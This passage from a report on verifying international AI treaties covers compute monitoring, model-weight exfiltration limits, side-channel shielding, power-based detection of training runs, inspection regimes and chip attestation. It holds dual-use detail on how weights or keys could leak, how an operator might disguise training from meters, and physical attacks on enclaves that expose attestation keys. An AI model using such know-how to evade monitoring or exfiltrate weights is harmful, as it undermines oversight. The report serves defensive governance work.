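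Under the draft, the company's own security chief or site manager certifies the building. The Task Force lists the value of this self-certification as an open question. Under a treaty, self-certification would be worthless to the Verifier.

### How long a leak takes

Like RAND's SL4 list, the SL5 draft includes a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, which it applies to a Weight Enclave. The limit still works if an intruder has taken over the software undetected.

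A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. At 5 kilobits per second, a thief would need

8 × 10¹² ÷ 5,000 = 1.6 × 10⁹ seconds

or about 51 years. The same calculation gives very different results for smaller secrets and faster links.

| Secret | Size | At 5 kilobits per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a very large model | 1 terabyte | 51 years | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
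| Weights of a mid-sized model | 70 gigabytes | 3.5 years | 6.5 days | 9 minutes |
| Training code, 50,000 lines of 40 characters | 2 megabytes | 53 minutes | 16 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 0.05 seconds | Under a millisecond | Under a microsecond |

A bandwidth limit therefore protects large secrets, which in practice means model weights. It does almost nothing to protect the training code, and an encryption key can leak in a twentieth of a second even at the lowest rate. Any limit that allows useful messages through would also let a key out, so small secrets need other protection. For keys, the SL5 draft calls for a dedicated store inside the AI chip that the rest of the server cannot read.

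A stolen key can also defeat the limit on weights. A spy who has copied an encrypted drive, for example while a courier was carrying it, needs only the 256-bit key to read the whole model. Harack and colleagues suggest delivering data and keys separately, and encrypting each key so that only the destination machine can use it. The table's figure of 51 years applies only if thieves cannot get an encrypted copy of the weights.

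The Task Force has not yet set a number for the limit. It notes that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. If a hall serves millions of users and sends out a gigabit per second of legitimate answers, the limit has to be at least that high, and at that rate a terabyte could leave in 2.2 hours. The Task Force proposes doing more of the work inside the enclave, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combining results before they leave. This works much better for a laboratory that uses its model for its own research than for a public chatbot.

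### Adding defenses to an existing hall

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines what engineers could add to existing data centers. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper is based on a three-week literature survey, and its example design has no prototype yet.

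In MIRI's setting, the Prover owns the building, while the Verifier sends inspectors and installs network taps, which record or fingerprint the traffic on data links. The taps are useless if data can travel around them, so the Verifier has to block or watch every other route. MIRI also assumes a covert adversary, one that cheats only where it expects not to get caught. Defenders usually have to stop every attack, but here the violator loses if even one attempt is detected. Each layer of detection adds to the violator's risk, even if no layer is perfect.

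MIRI would tolerate hidden leakage of single-digit kilobits per second because the Verifier's fear is of secret links between halls, and links that slow would be of little use for training. A full update to a model is roughly as large as the model itself, so sending one for a terabyte-sized model at 5 kilobits per second would take 51 years. Even if the Prover could compress each update by a factor of 1,000, sending it would take about 19 days, and a training run needs a great many updates. Over a hidden gigabit link, the same compressed update would take eight seconds. The Verifier can therefore concentrate on fast leaks.

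That makes the defenses much cheaper. The Verifier can ignore channels that are inherently slow, such as heat and magnetic fields that pass through metal. The enclosures also don't have to be perfect. AI racks need openings for strong airflow, heavy power cables and many optical fibers, and each opening makes it harder to reach the NSA's level of shielding.

The calculation behind this is the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which any signal can carry data through noise:

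C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. To limit a band 1 gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit per second, S/N must be below about 7 × 10⁻⁷, which means the signal must be about 1.4 million times (62 dB) weaker than the noise.

The Verifier can change both parts of that ratio, using metal to weaken the signal and a jammer, which transmits random noise, to raise the noise. If the noise is 30 dB stronger than any signal the Prover could send without discovery, the metal has to block only the other 32 dB. Ordinary sheet metal with carefully shaped openings can then replace an enclosure that blocks 100 dB.

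The noise would also hide a forbidden signal from the Verifier, but the Verifier generates the noise and can subtract it from what its own sensors pick up. Ordinary radios have already reduced noise this way by 39 dB, or a factor of about 8,000. Alternatively, the Verifier can briefly switch off the jammer and listen, at times the Prover cannot predict.

MIRI's example design surrounds a group of eight racks and combines different defenses for each route.

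| Route out of the racks | Main defenses |
|---|---|
| Radio waves | Sheet-metal enclosure, metal between racks, jammers, listening antennas |
| Power cables | Filters for high frequencies, added noise and sensors for low ones |
| Optical fibers | Equipment at the boundary that receives the light and sends a fresh signal, or inspections and sensors of undisclosed sensitivity |
| Sound in air | The same metal, noise and microphones |
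| Vibration in solids | Air between racks, vibration-damping supports |
| Cooling water | A break where the water falls through air into a transparent tank, electrical grounding |
| Tunnels under the floor | Tempered glass under each rack, which shatters if somebody drills into it |

One layer is seldom enough. On the power cables, for example, a filter has to let the supply current through, so it usually leaves a band of several kilohertz open. With a 10-kilohertz band and a signal as strong as the noise, the theorem allows 10 kilobits per second on each cable. A group of eight racks has 64 cables, which together could carry 640 kilobits per second, more than a hundred times what MIRI would tolerate. MIRI therefore adds noise that the Verifier can subtract, and expects this to cut each cable's capacity to tens of bits per second. At 50 bits per second each, the 64 cables would carry 3.2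 kilobits per second, which is within the limit.

MIRI estimates that the materials would cost less than 1 percent of the price of the computers they protect. It is less sure about the cost of the power filters, and about whether even a destructive search of the hardware would find a well-hidden device. The design depends on MIRI's list of routes being complete, which MIRI calls a strong claim. MIRI expects states to build a prototype and attack it before they rely on the design.

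The tolerated leakage of five kilobits per second can carry about 600 characters of text each second, so a forbidden model that fits inside one enclosure could still send out its answers. The Verifier therefore also needs separate checks on what the machines inside are running. The same rate is enough to leak one of the Prover's keys, so MIRI's figure suits the Verifier's fear of hidden training links much better than the Prover's fear of theft.

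### Sensors that leak

MIRI's design also puts the Verifier's antennas a few steps from the Prover's racks, although TEMPEST rules exist to keep foreign antennas away from such equipment. A sensor good enough to detect a hidden computation may also pick up the secrets of a permitted one.

Power readings are the best-studied example. *Energon* (2025) recorded the power draw of an NVIDIA A40, a data center chip, while it ran four language models of different sizes. Each model produced its own pattern, which could help an observer identify it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a newer chip, an NVIDIA H200, and took ten million readings per second. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and work unrelated to AI with 97 percent accuracy, including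 for models it had not seen. They also cite earlier attacks that used physical side channels to recover the design and weights of neural networks, as well as users' text.

The 97 percent result is good news for verification because the Verifier's own probe measures the current directly, whereas the Prover's software controls the chip's built-in power readings and could falsify them. In 2025, Harack and colleagues thought that even detailed power data could not reliably show what kind of work a data center was doing. Gargiulo and Kulp have since shown otherwise for a single chip, although they tested only one H200. But a probe on every chip, taking millions of readings per second, would also give the Verifier's analysts a lot of data from which to extract secrets.

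Harack and colleagues propose aggregating the readings. They accept that 1,000 readings per second from one chip can leak data, even when the chip encrypts its work. But they consider it infeasible for aggregated readings to pose the same danger, because a hall's total combines thousands of chips and smooths out rapid changes.

If a meter records each reading as a 12-bit number, ten million readings per second produce 120 megabits per second, enough to carry a terabyte in less than 19 hours. At two readings per second, the meter produces only 24 bits per second, and a terabyte would take more than 10,000 years. These are upper limits, and real readings contain far less useful information. A key is again the exception, since its 256 bits would fit into 11 seconds of even the slow readings. To send a key this way, a spy would already need a program inside the hall that could change the hall's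 total power draw enough to show up in the readings.

In 2025 it was unclear whether such coarse readings would still be useful to the Verifier. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that the readings can reveal training, at least in simulation. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and the whole building's power draw rises and falls with this cycle. Inference has no such steady rhythm, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times. The rhythm of training drifts as chips slow down or heat up, so Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar that follows a tone as its pitch changes.

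The method needs only one meter for the building, which must take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When the operator made no attempt to hide training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of honest cases. At that rate, an honest site would trigger about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 five-minute periods. A practical system would have to combine many periods to support an accusation.

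Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways in which an operator might disguise the rhythm, and only one worked against their method. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87 percent of training runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the computation needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 percent.

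These results depend on a model of how data centers draw power, and no one has yet confirmed them at a real site with many chips. The meter detects a rhythm rather than training, so other equipment with a similar cycle can set it off. It would work best as a trigger for closer checks. As another safeguard, Harack and colleagues suggest that an inspection program, rather than a person, read the measurements. They recommend this especially for military sites, because precisely timed measurements of sounds or electromagnetic pulses could reveal where a secret facility is.

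Power conditioning can interfere with power metering, since one is meant to hide what the other measures. Filters need not interfere, because they block fast variations, which can carry detailed secrets, and let the slow rhythm of training through. Batteries are more of a problem. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough energy store between the chips and the meter would erase the rhythm completely, but they did not simulate that case. The Prover would have an innocent reason to install such a store, because the power swings of large training runs are already a problem for grid operators. The two states would therefore have to agree on where the meter goes and how much energy storage is allowed between it and the chips.

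## Inspection, seals and continuous monitoring

Agreeing on where to put the meter achieves little if the Prover can rewire the hall a month later. The Verifier needs to know that the building contains only the declared equipment, all of it, and that nobody alters it between visits. Confirming that a chip is present takes one look, which is much easier than confirming that there are no others, because that requires searching every possible hiding place. Harack and colleagues note that verification usually handles this problem by starting from declarations. The Prover lists every chip, server and cable. Any unlisted item that inspectors find is then a violation, so they don't have to work out what it does.

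### One chip, from the factory to the shredder

The record for each of the 10,000 AI chips in the Prover's hall should start before the chip arrives. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) report that fewer than 20 plants in the world fabricate the most advanced AI chips. They propose following each chip from the plant to its data center and keeping a registry of owners and locations, which they think could be feasible in less than a year. They know of no central record of the millions of chips already sold, so tracing those would be harder.

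When the crate arrives, inspectors have to confirm that the chip inside is the one in the registry. A printed serial number is easy to copy. A secret key inside the chip is harder to copy, though its security is uncertain. Harack and colleagues also mention a low-tech option, glue mixed with glitter. Inspectors put a dab on the chip's package and photograph it. The flakes settle at random, so even the person who applied the glue can't make a second dab that matches the photograph.

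The photograph identifies the chip but doesn't show what is inside it. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. Destroying a few samples wouldn't show that the other chips are safe, because nobody knows how to prove that two chips are identical. A back door added at the factory would therefore pass this inspection. Inspectors can establish only that the chip is the one both sides accepted and that it is still where they left it.

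Inspectors watch technicians install the server, compare it and its cables with the declared plan, and look for parts that aren't on the plan. The SL5 Task Force wants operators to test a sample of chips before accepting them, and to examine critical hardware with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Its draft gives these checks to the owner, but a Verifier could ask to take part. The technicians then close the server and the inspectors seal it.

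When a chip fails, technicians have to break a seal to replace it. If, for illustration, 5 percent of chips fail each year, a hall with about 10,000 chips would lose about ten a week. Inspectors could live near the site to supervise replacements. Otherwise, the Prover's staff could replace each chip on camera and keep the old chip and broken seal for the inspectors' next visit. Spare servers that inspectors have already checked and sealed would keep the hall running in the meantime.

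A failed chip is harder to deal with than its replacement. The Prover won't let a foreign inspector take it away because it may still contain keys, but the Verifier can't accept a written statement that it was thrown out, since a chip reported as failed may still work in another building. If the Prover falsely reported 500 failures a year, it would have 1,500 unregistered chips after three years. The simplest solution is for both sides to watch the chip being shredded and then close its entry in the registry.

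### Why evidence is the easier aim

A seal is tamper-evident, meaning it makes interference visible afterwards. A tamper-resistant device makes interference hard to carry out, for example with a hardened case or a sensor that erases the memory when somebody drills into it.

The Prover owns the building, has a state's laboratories and several years to work, and can practice on identical cases. A tamper-resistant case has to withstand everything the Prover tries in that time, but a seal can be broken as long as this always leaves a trace the Prover can't repair. Random marks are therefore useful. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) notes that many low-tech seals rely on physical randomness so that nobody can fake or reproduce a broken seal.

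*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, cites more than 23,000 seals in use at nuclear facilities. By contrast, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-proof enclosures for servers among the open research problems. False alarms also do less harm with seals. A damaged seal leads to a dispute and another inspection, whereas a self-erasing enclosure may ruin an expensive machine if somebody bumps the rack.

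But if the Prover opens a server the day after an inspection, the Verifier won't find out until the next one. Monthly visits may be enough to catch a training run that takes several months, but not to protect a key, which the Prover could extract once and then use to sign false reports for weeks. Late detection also doesn't protect the Prover from theft, since finding a broken seal doesn't bring back stolen weights. The SL5 draft therefore requires tamper protection for the chip's computing cores and memory, and suggests automatic erasure as one possible response. Scher and Thiergart add that seals need enforcement because they don't stop a state that is willing to be caught.

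A seal on the lid also doesn't reveal tampering through the back wall. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a way to monitor the whole inside of a computer's enclosure. Radio waves bounce around the case, and a probe or a moved part changes the pattern at the receiver. A later design, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), adds a panel with adjustable reflections, which should make the expected signal harder to fake. Either design would be difficult to use in AI servers, since fans and heat may also change the pattern.

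For the hall as a whole, Harack and colleagues suggest overlapping sensors, including ordinary and infrared cameras, microphones, radar and accelerometers. These should detect a person opening a rack without revealing what the chips are computing. They say such monitoring does not affect the Prover's security if done correctly. That seems optimistic for microphones and cameras, given how much a nearby sensor can pick up. Fixed cameras whose view is limited to the aisles and rack doors would be the easiest exception to make to the SL5 draft's ban on such devices.

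### How many chips to check

Inspectors can't examine every chip. Harack and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped 3.76 million data center chips in 2023. At ten minutes per chip, one inspector working full time would need more than 300 years to look at each chip once. Harack and colleagues would therefore use inspectors to check each hall fully at the start, recheck small parts of it after repairs, and make random visits. The Verifier could also demand a challenge inspection of a place it names.

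Random sampling gets a lot out of a few inspectors. Baker and colleagues combine it with tamper-evident enclosures, so that inspectors examine only some of the enclosures on each visit. If the hall has N chips, the Prover has altered k of them and the inspectors examine n at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is roughly

1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

If 100 of 10,000 chips have been altered, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the Prover has altered only ten, the chance falls to 26 percent. But if the traces remain and inspectors recognize them, drawing a new sample of 300 every month for a year would still catch the Prover about 97 percent of the time, which should discourage a covert adversary.

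The Prover has much better odds if it needs only one altered device, because that device would escape all 12 visits about 69 percent of the time. Sampling therefore works well against a secret training run, which needs many chips, but poorly against a single hidden transmitter. The Verifier has to rely on shielding and listening antennas to guard against a transmitter.

Challenge inspections could cover places that routine inspections leave out, but states have been reluctant to use them. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, report that formal challenges tend to go unused when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose that anomalies in the computing data trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. A building's power meter could supply one such trigger. Harack and colleagues warn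 that a state might abuse challenges by demanding access for reasons unrelated to the agreement, so the two sides would have to define in advance where inspectors may go.

### Thirteen years at a factory gate

If inspectors can control what enters and leaves a building, they don't have to keep searching it. In arms control, this approach is called portal monitoring. According to *Portal Monitoring Considerations for Treaty Verification Applications* (2025), it depends on a defined perimeter, the location of the entrances and the sensors there.

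The best-known example comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Each superpower could station up to 30 inspectors around the clock at a missile plant in the other's territory. According to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), American inspectors were at Votkinsk in Russia and Soviet inspectors were at Magna, Utah. The monitoring ran from 1988 to 31 May 2001.

At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles a week passed through a two-mile fence around a working rocket factory. Soviet inspectors could watch every vehicle that left, but could inspect only those with cargo large enough to be the first stage of a banned American missile. All such vehicles had to use a single road. The size rule covered every shipment that could contain a banned first stage without interfering with most of the factory's business.

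Votkinsk was harder, because the plant still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile, and the Americans had to make sure no banned SS-20 left in its place. They installed an X-ray scanner that measured a missile's second stage inside its railcar. In early 1990 Soviet officials objected to the scanner's tape storage, operating procedures and X-ray safety rules. In March they sent out three missiles without a scan, and the US Secretary of State protested. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the site and agreed on changes, and the scanner was working by the end of the month.

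The treaty allowed the scanner, and the two sides had signed detailed rules for it only a few months earlier, but they still argued about who would keep its recordings. A camera or network tap in an AI hall would record much more, so the parties should agree on how to store and delete its data before installing it.

### A yes or no from a box

Scanning a missile reveals its size, which both sides already knew, but measuring a nuclear warhead could reveal its design. To verify the dismantling of warheads, specialists therefore developed the information barrier, a device between the radiation detector and the inspector. It compares the measurement with agreed properties of a real warhead, or with a template recorded from one, and shows only the result. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes the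 ideal version, in which an inspector dealing with an honest host learns only whether the object is genuine or a hoax.

The United Kingdom and Norway tried out such inspections in exercises between two fictional states. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, first played the nuclear power, and the two countries later swapped roles. They also worked together on designing an information barrier. An inspection program that reads a secret model and outputs only pass or fail applies the same idea to AI.

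*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) warns that hidden functions in the barrier's software or electronics could leak secrets to the inspectors or approve fake warheads. The host and the inspectors therefore need different assurances about the barrier. In arms control, certification means the host satisfies itself that the equipment is safe and leaks nothing, and authentication means the inspectors satisfy themselves that its results are true.

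Each side also has to trust equipment that the other has handled. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes how this worked under New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Inspectors had to send equipment 30 days ahead, the host had eight hours to examine it, and the host controlled its storage. These rules protected the host well, but they also left the inspectors' instruments in the host's custody for a time. The paper proposes testing such an instrument by feeding it varied inputs and comparing its responses with those of a trusted one.

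The host can get similar protection without holding the working instrument for long. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* suggests that inspectors supply several copies and that the host take apart all but two, which the inspectors then use interchangeably. If inspectors bring 20 copies and have rigged one, the rigged copy has a one-in-ten chance of not being taken apart. This method suits simple devices such as network taps, but not AI chips.

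Physicists are also trying to remove digital electronics from warhead verification. The method in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) replaces the digitizer and the computing system behind it, so the two sides no longer have to authenticate that hardware. AI monitoring can't do without digital electronics, because the evidence is itself digital, but designers can keep the devices simple and build them from older chips that both sides can examine.

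### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The nuclear record is partly encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines three groups of treaties, on the spread, number and testing of nuclear weapons. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failures, although there were few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker, earlier systems did fail. When international inspectors concentrated on declared nuclear sites, they repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections. Similarly, even perfect seals on one AI hall provide no evidence that a second hall doesn't exist elsewhere, so the registry has to track chips from the factory onward.

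Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main obstacles to verifying AI training would be no worse than those that states overcame in nuclear verification. Those states accepted considerable intrusion, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But this argument assumes that somebody first develops secure and affordable ways to inspect AI hardware without exposing secrets.

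Inspecting AI data centers will still differ from inspecting missiles and warheads. Inspectors who watch a missile being cut up know it is gone, but a state that deletes a model in front of them may have another copy. The fence at Magna worked because a rocket stage is too big for a person to carry out, whereas the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model fit on a small drive. Portal guards at an AI hall would have to search people as well as trucks, both entering and leaving, since a visitor could bring in a transmitter. A large AI hall also needs repairs every week, while a warhead can stay under seal for years.

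Inspectors also have a less clear question to answer for AI chips than for chemical weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Finding the declared chips in the declared places doesn't show what they computed. Inspection rules would also need frequent revision, because AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, while the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely hold.

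Good verification is not enough to make a treaty last. New START has expired, and *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) notes that no nuclear arms control agreement is now in force. An AI agreement would have to draw on experience with nuclear verification while the people who have it are still available.

### Inspectors who can never pass the vetting

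A facility with seals and cameras still needs rules for who may enter the hall. The SL5 draft assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for basic corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the model weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the US government's form for security clearances. From SenL-3 up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. SenL-4 adds interviews with employees and their references and requires notice of travel. SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after the person leaves the job. The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

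Only people with SenL-5 clearance may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Anyone else, including a SenL-4 employee or a supplier's technician, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the operator logs everything the visitor does.

An inspector from a rival state could never pass this vetting. A duty to report foreign contacts makes little sense for someone who works for a foreign government. Under the draft's rules, inspectors would have to enter as escorted visitors, much as they did under the INF Treaty. American inspectors at Votkinsk lived on about two and a half acres, had to ask a day in advance to leave, and went everywhere with an escort.

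Escorts protect the Prover, but they can also steer inspectors away from a particular rack. The Verifier can limit this by choosing racks to inspect at random and announcing them only at the door. The two-person rule would also work better with a Prover technician and a Verifier inspector, because their opposing interests give each a reason to watch the other.

Inspectors' cameras and measuring devices should stay at the site, in a cabinet with a seal from each side, so that inspectors don't carry in anything that could hide a bug. Harack and colleagues suggest that engineers from the rival states develop this equipment together, as American and Soviet teams did in the Cold War, or publish the designs and pay outsiders to find flaws.

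The Prover's own employees may also provide evidence. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programs relatively simple and close to ready, but are uncertain how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues expect little from either when the stakes are high, since a state can give the secret work to loyal people and keep them away from interviewers. Altering hundreds of sealed servers would still require more accomplices than hiding a single transmitter.

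Remote monitoring reduces the number of foreigners in the data hall. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that international organizations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. For AI, they recommend continuous monitoring as the main layer, with visits as a backup. That would also ease a hiring problem, since inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons bodies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 or more. But cameras break and power fails, and after any gap in the recording the Verifier has to send someone back into the hall to check the seals by hand.

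## Trusting the chip's own report

Inspectors who find every seal intact know that the declared chips are in place, but not what those chips have been computing. Recent chips can provide some of that information by producing a signed statement of which software they are running, a procedure called remote attestation. Baker and colleagues think that features built into the chip could eventually verify claims with the smallest margin of error. They also see severe security problems, including that the Verifier may have no reason to trust the chip's supplier.

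### From a secret key to a signed report

Attestation relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a private key to produce signatures and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. During production, the manufacturer gives each chip its own private key, for example by burning it into microscopic fuses. This key is the chip's root of trust. Anyone who copies it can sign false reports in the chip's name, and the signatures will look valid.

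Next, the chip starts up and loads its firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that NVIDIA's chips accept only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the next restart.

A signature on the firmware shows who approved it, but not what else the machine is running. The machine therefore also keeps a record of everything it loads, a method called measured boot, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes. Before a new program starts, the software already running computes its hash and mixes the result into a protected register:

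new value = H(old value, H(program))

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a change to any program changes the final value. A malicious program that starts later can't restore the old value, because the register accepts no other operation.

The Verifier now sends the chip a random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number and the register values. Without the random number, the Prover could send an old report from a day when the chip was running approved software. The Verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the register values with those of the software it has approved.

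A chip's report can also control access to secret data. Confidential computing sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, which even the machine's administrator can't read. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how to load an encrypted model into one. A program in the enclave sends its evidence to a key server, which passes it to a checking service. The key server releases the decryption key only if the evidence matches the approved values, and the enclave then decrypts the model inside its own memory.

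In this arrangement, the checking service sends the evidence about an NVIDIA chip to a service that NVIDIA runs. That is convenient for a bank that rents servers, but a Chinese Verifier would be relying on an American company to confirm that the chips in an American military data hall were genuine. The Verifier could check the signatures itself, but it would still have to trust that NVIDIA had issued the keys honestly and kept no copies.

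### Attestation in the Prover's hall

Suppose the Prover wants to show that its military model passes the biological-weapons test. It encrypts the weights, the Verifier encrypts the questions, and each side keeps its own key. Both sides read the test program in full and work out which register values it should produce. They load the program into an enclave. Each side checks the signed report for itself and then releases its key. The program runs the test and outputs only "pass" or "fail". Harack and colleagues add that earlier commitments would show each side that the program is using the right files.

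Checking the compute limit requires much more, because the Verifier needs reports from the whole hall for the whole year. All 10,000 chips would have to run logging software that both sides have approved. The software would count operations, assign them to jobs and regularly commit to the weights in training. The operations logged for the declared run should total 3.5 × 10²⁵. The logs should also show that no job on the other 265 days continued to train the same model.

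If the Prover unplugs a chip and moves it to another building, the chip sends no logs, so the Verifier has to notice that it is missing. Harack and colleagues suggest liveness pings, random challenges that every chip must answer every few seconds using its private key. The delay before an answer also limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most about 150 kilometers away, since the signal makes a round trip. Armed forces might not want to reveal even that much about their chips' location, though a looser time limit would reveal less.

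The pings themselves create a possible leak. If each answer takes up 64 bytes and each chip answers every ten seconds, the hall sends out

10,000 × 64 × 8 ÷ 10 = 512,000 bits per second

or about a hundred times the hidden leakage that MIRI would tolerate. Many signature methods include random numbers, and a malicious chip could choose them to carry a message. At that rate, a terabyte of weights could leave in about six months. It would be safer for a simple device inside the hall, which both sides have examined, to check the answers and send out one short summary.

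Harack and colleagues also describe a way to enforce the checks. Approved software would encrypt a finished model with two keys, one from each side, before the model leaves the chips. The Prover could not use the model until the Verifier finished its checks and handed over its key. This gives the Prover a strong reason to cooperate, since it may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the training run. But a Verifier could invent doubts to keep a rival from using a legal model, so the treaty would need a deadline or an arbiter.

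All of these uses depend on private keys that nobody has copied. In ordinary confidential computing, the customer wants protection from the building's owner. For the secret test questions, the Verifier is in much the same position. The compute logs are different, because the Prover writes the training code and benefits from false reports.

### What current AI chips offer

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for AI chips with its Hopper generation and extended it in the next two, Blackwell and Rubin. The main change has been how many chips can share one protected area.

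| Generation | Largest protected group | Links between AI chips in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8 AI chips | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell | 8 AI chips | Encrypted |
| Rubin | 72 AI chips and 36 host processors | Encrypted |

The figures for Hopper and Blackwell come from Nertney and Mandakolathur. The Rubin row describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a full rack that NVIDIA announced in January 2026. According to VentureBeat, it was the first product to extend confidential computing to an entire rack. For the Prover's 10,000 chips, this reduces the number of protected groups from 1,250 to 139. A large training run would still send data between the groups, and those connections would need their own encryption.

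NVIDIA advertises that its protected machines reach up to 98 percent of the performance of unprotected ones, so by its figures speed is no longer a strong objection. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported that on 21 October 2026 NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets AI companies run their best models on dedicated servers in other companies' data centers. The model's owner checks the servers itself and does not have to trust the data center's operator. There is now commercial demand for machines that hide data from their operators, and a treaty could benefit from it.

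According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's design covers software attacks and "basic physical attacks" but not "sophisticated physical attacks." One of its goals is to stop eavesdropping devices on the connections to the chip and to memory. Attacks that only shut a machine down are also out of scope, but this matters less under a treaty because a Prover who kept interrupting a test would make the Verifier suspicious.

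The SL5 Task Force asks for more. Its draft requires an AI chip to protect the model even if an attacker controls the rest of the server or has physical access to the chip. In particular, the chip must

- hold an identity key from the factory that the server cannot read;
- control access to its own memory, so that the host processor, the general-purpose chip that runs the server, cannot override it;
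- encrypt everything it sends to other AI chips;
- refuse firmware and programs without a valid signature;
- produce attestations that a remote party can check.

Blackwell doesn't meet the second requirement. Its memory protection and code checks depend on an enclave in the host processor, which is made by Intel or AMD in the systems Nertney and Mandakolathur describe. An attacker who breaks into that enclave can get around the AI chip's defenses. Rubin has the same kind of dependence because its protected area still includes host processors, but these are NVIDIA's own Vera chips, so the Verifier has one fewer manufacturer to trust.

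The Task Force also notes that signatures alone do not stop an attacker from combining several approved operations, each harmless by itself, into a sequence that leaks data. It sees promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for the Ascend AI chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. In this design, the host processor is outside the trusted part of the system. The AI chip controls access to its own memory, and its firmware attests the order in which tasks run, so nobody can rearrange them unnoticed.

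Ascend-CC suggests that a data center of Chinese chips could in principle attest its work as well as an American one, perhaps with a simpler root of trust. But publishing a design doesn't protect the chips that Chinese data centers already use. If only one side's chips can produce credible reports, a treaty based on attestation would be unequal.

Manufacturers have to design most of these features into the chip before production begins, so the Task Force urges AI companies to negotiate for them during the design stage. It lists as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time. RAND has a similar requirement. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5, provided that the enclave withstands physical attacks. A product cannot be assumed to meet that condition if its manufacturer excludes such attacks.

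### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, university researchers showed how much this exclusion matters by publishing three physical attacks on the enclaves of Intel processors (SGX and TDX) and AMD processors (SEV-SNP). Hopper and Blackwell rely on the same kind of enclave. DDR4 and DDR5 are the older and newer generations of server memory.

| Attack | Researchers | Products affected | Cost of equipment | What they reached |
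|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, University of Birmingham | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 | Data in protected memory, with attestation keys at risk |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue University | Intel SGX with DDR4 | About $1,000 | Data in protected memory, with attestation keys at risk |
| TEE.fail | Mainly Georgia Tech and Purdue | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys, some from fully updated machines |

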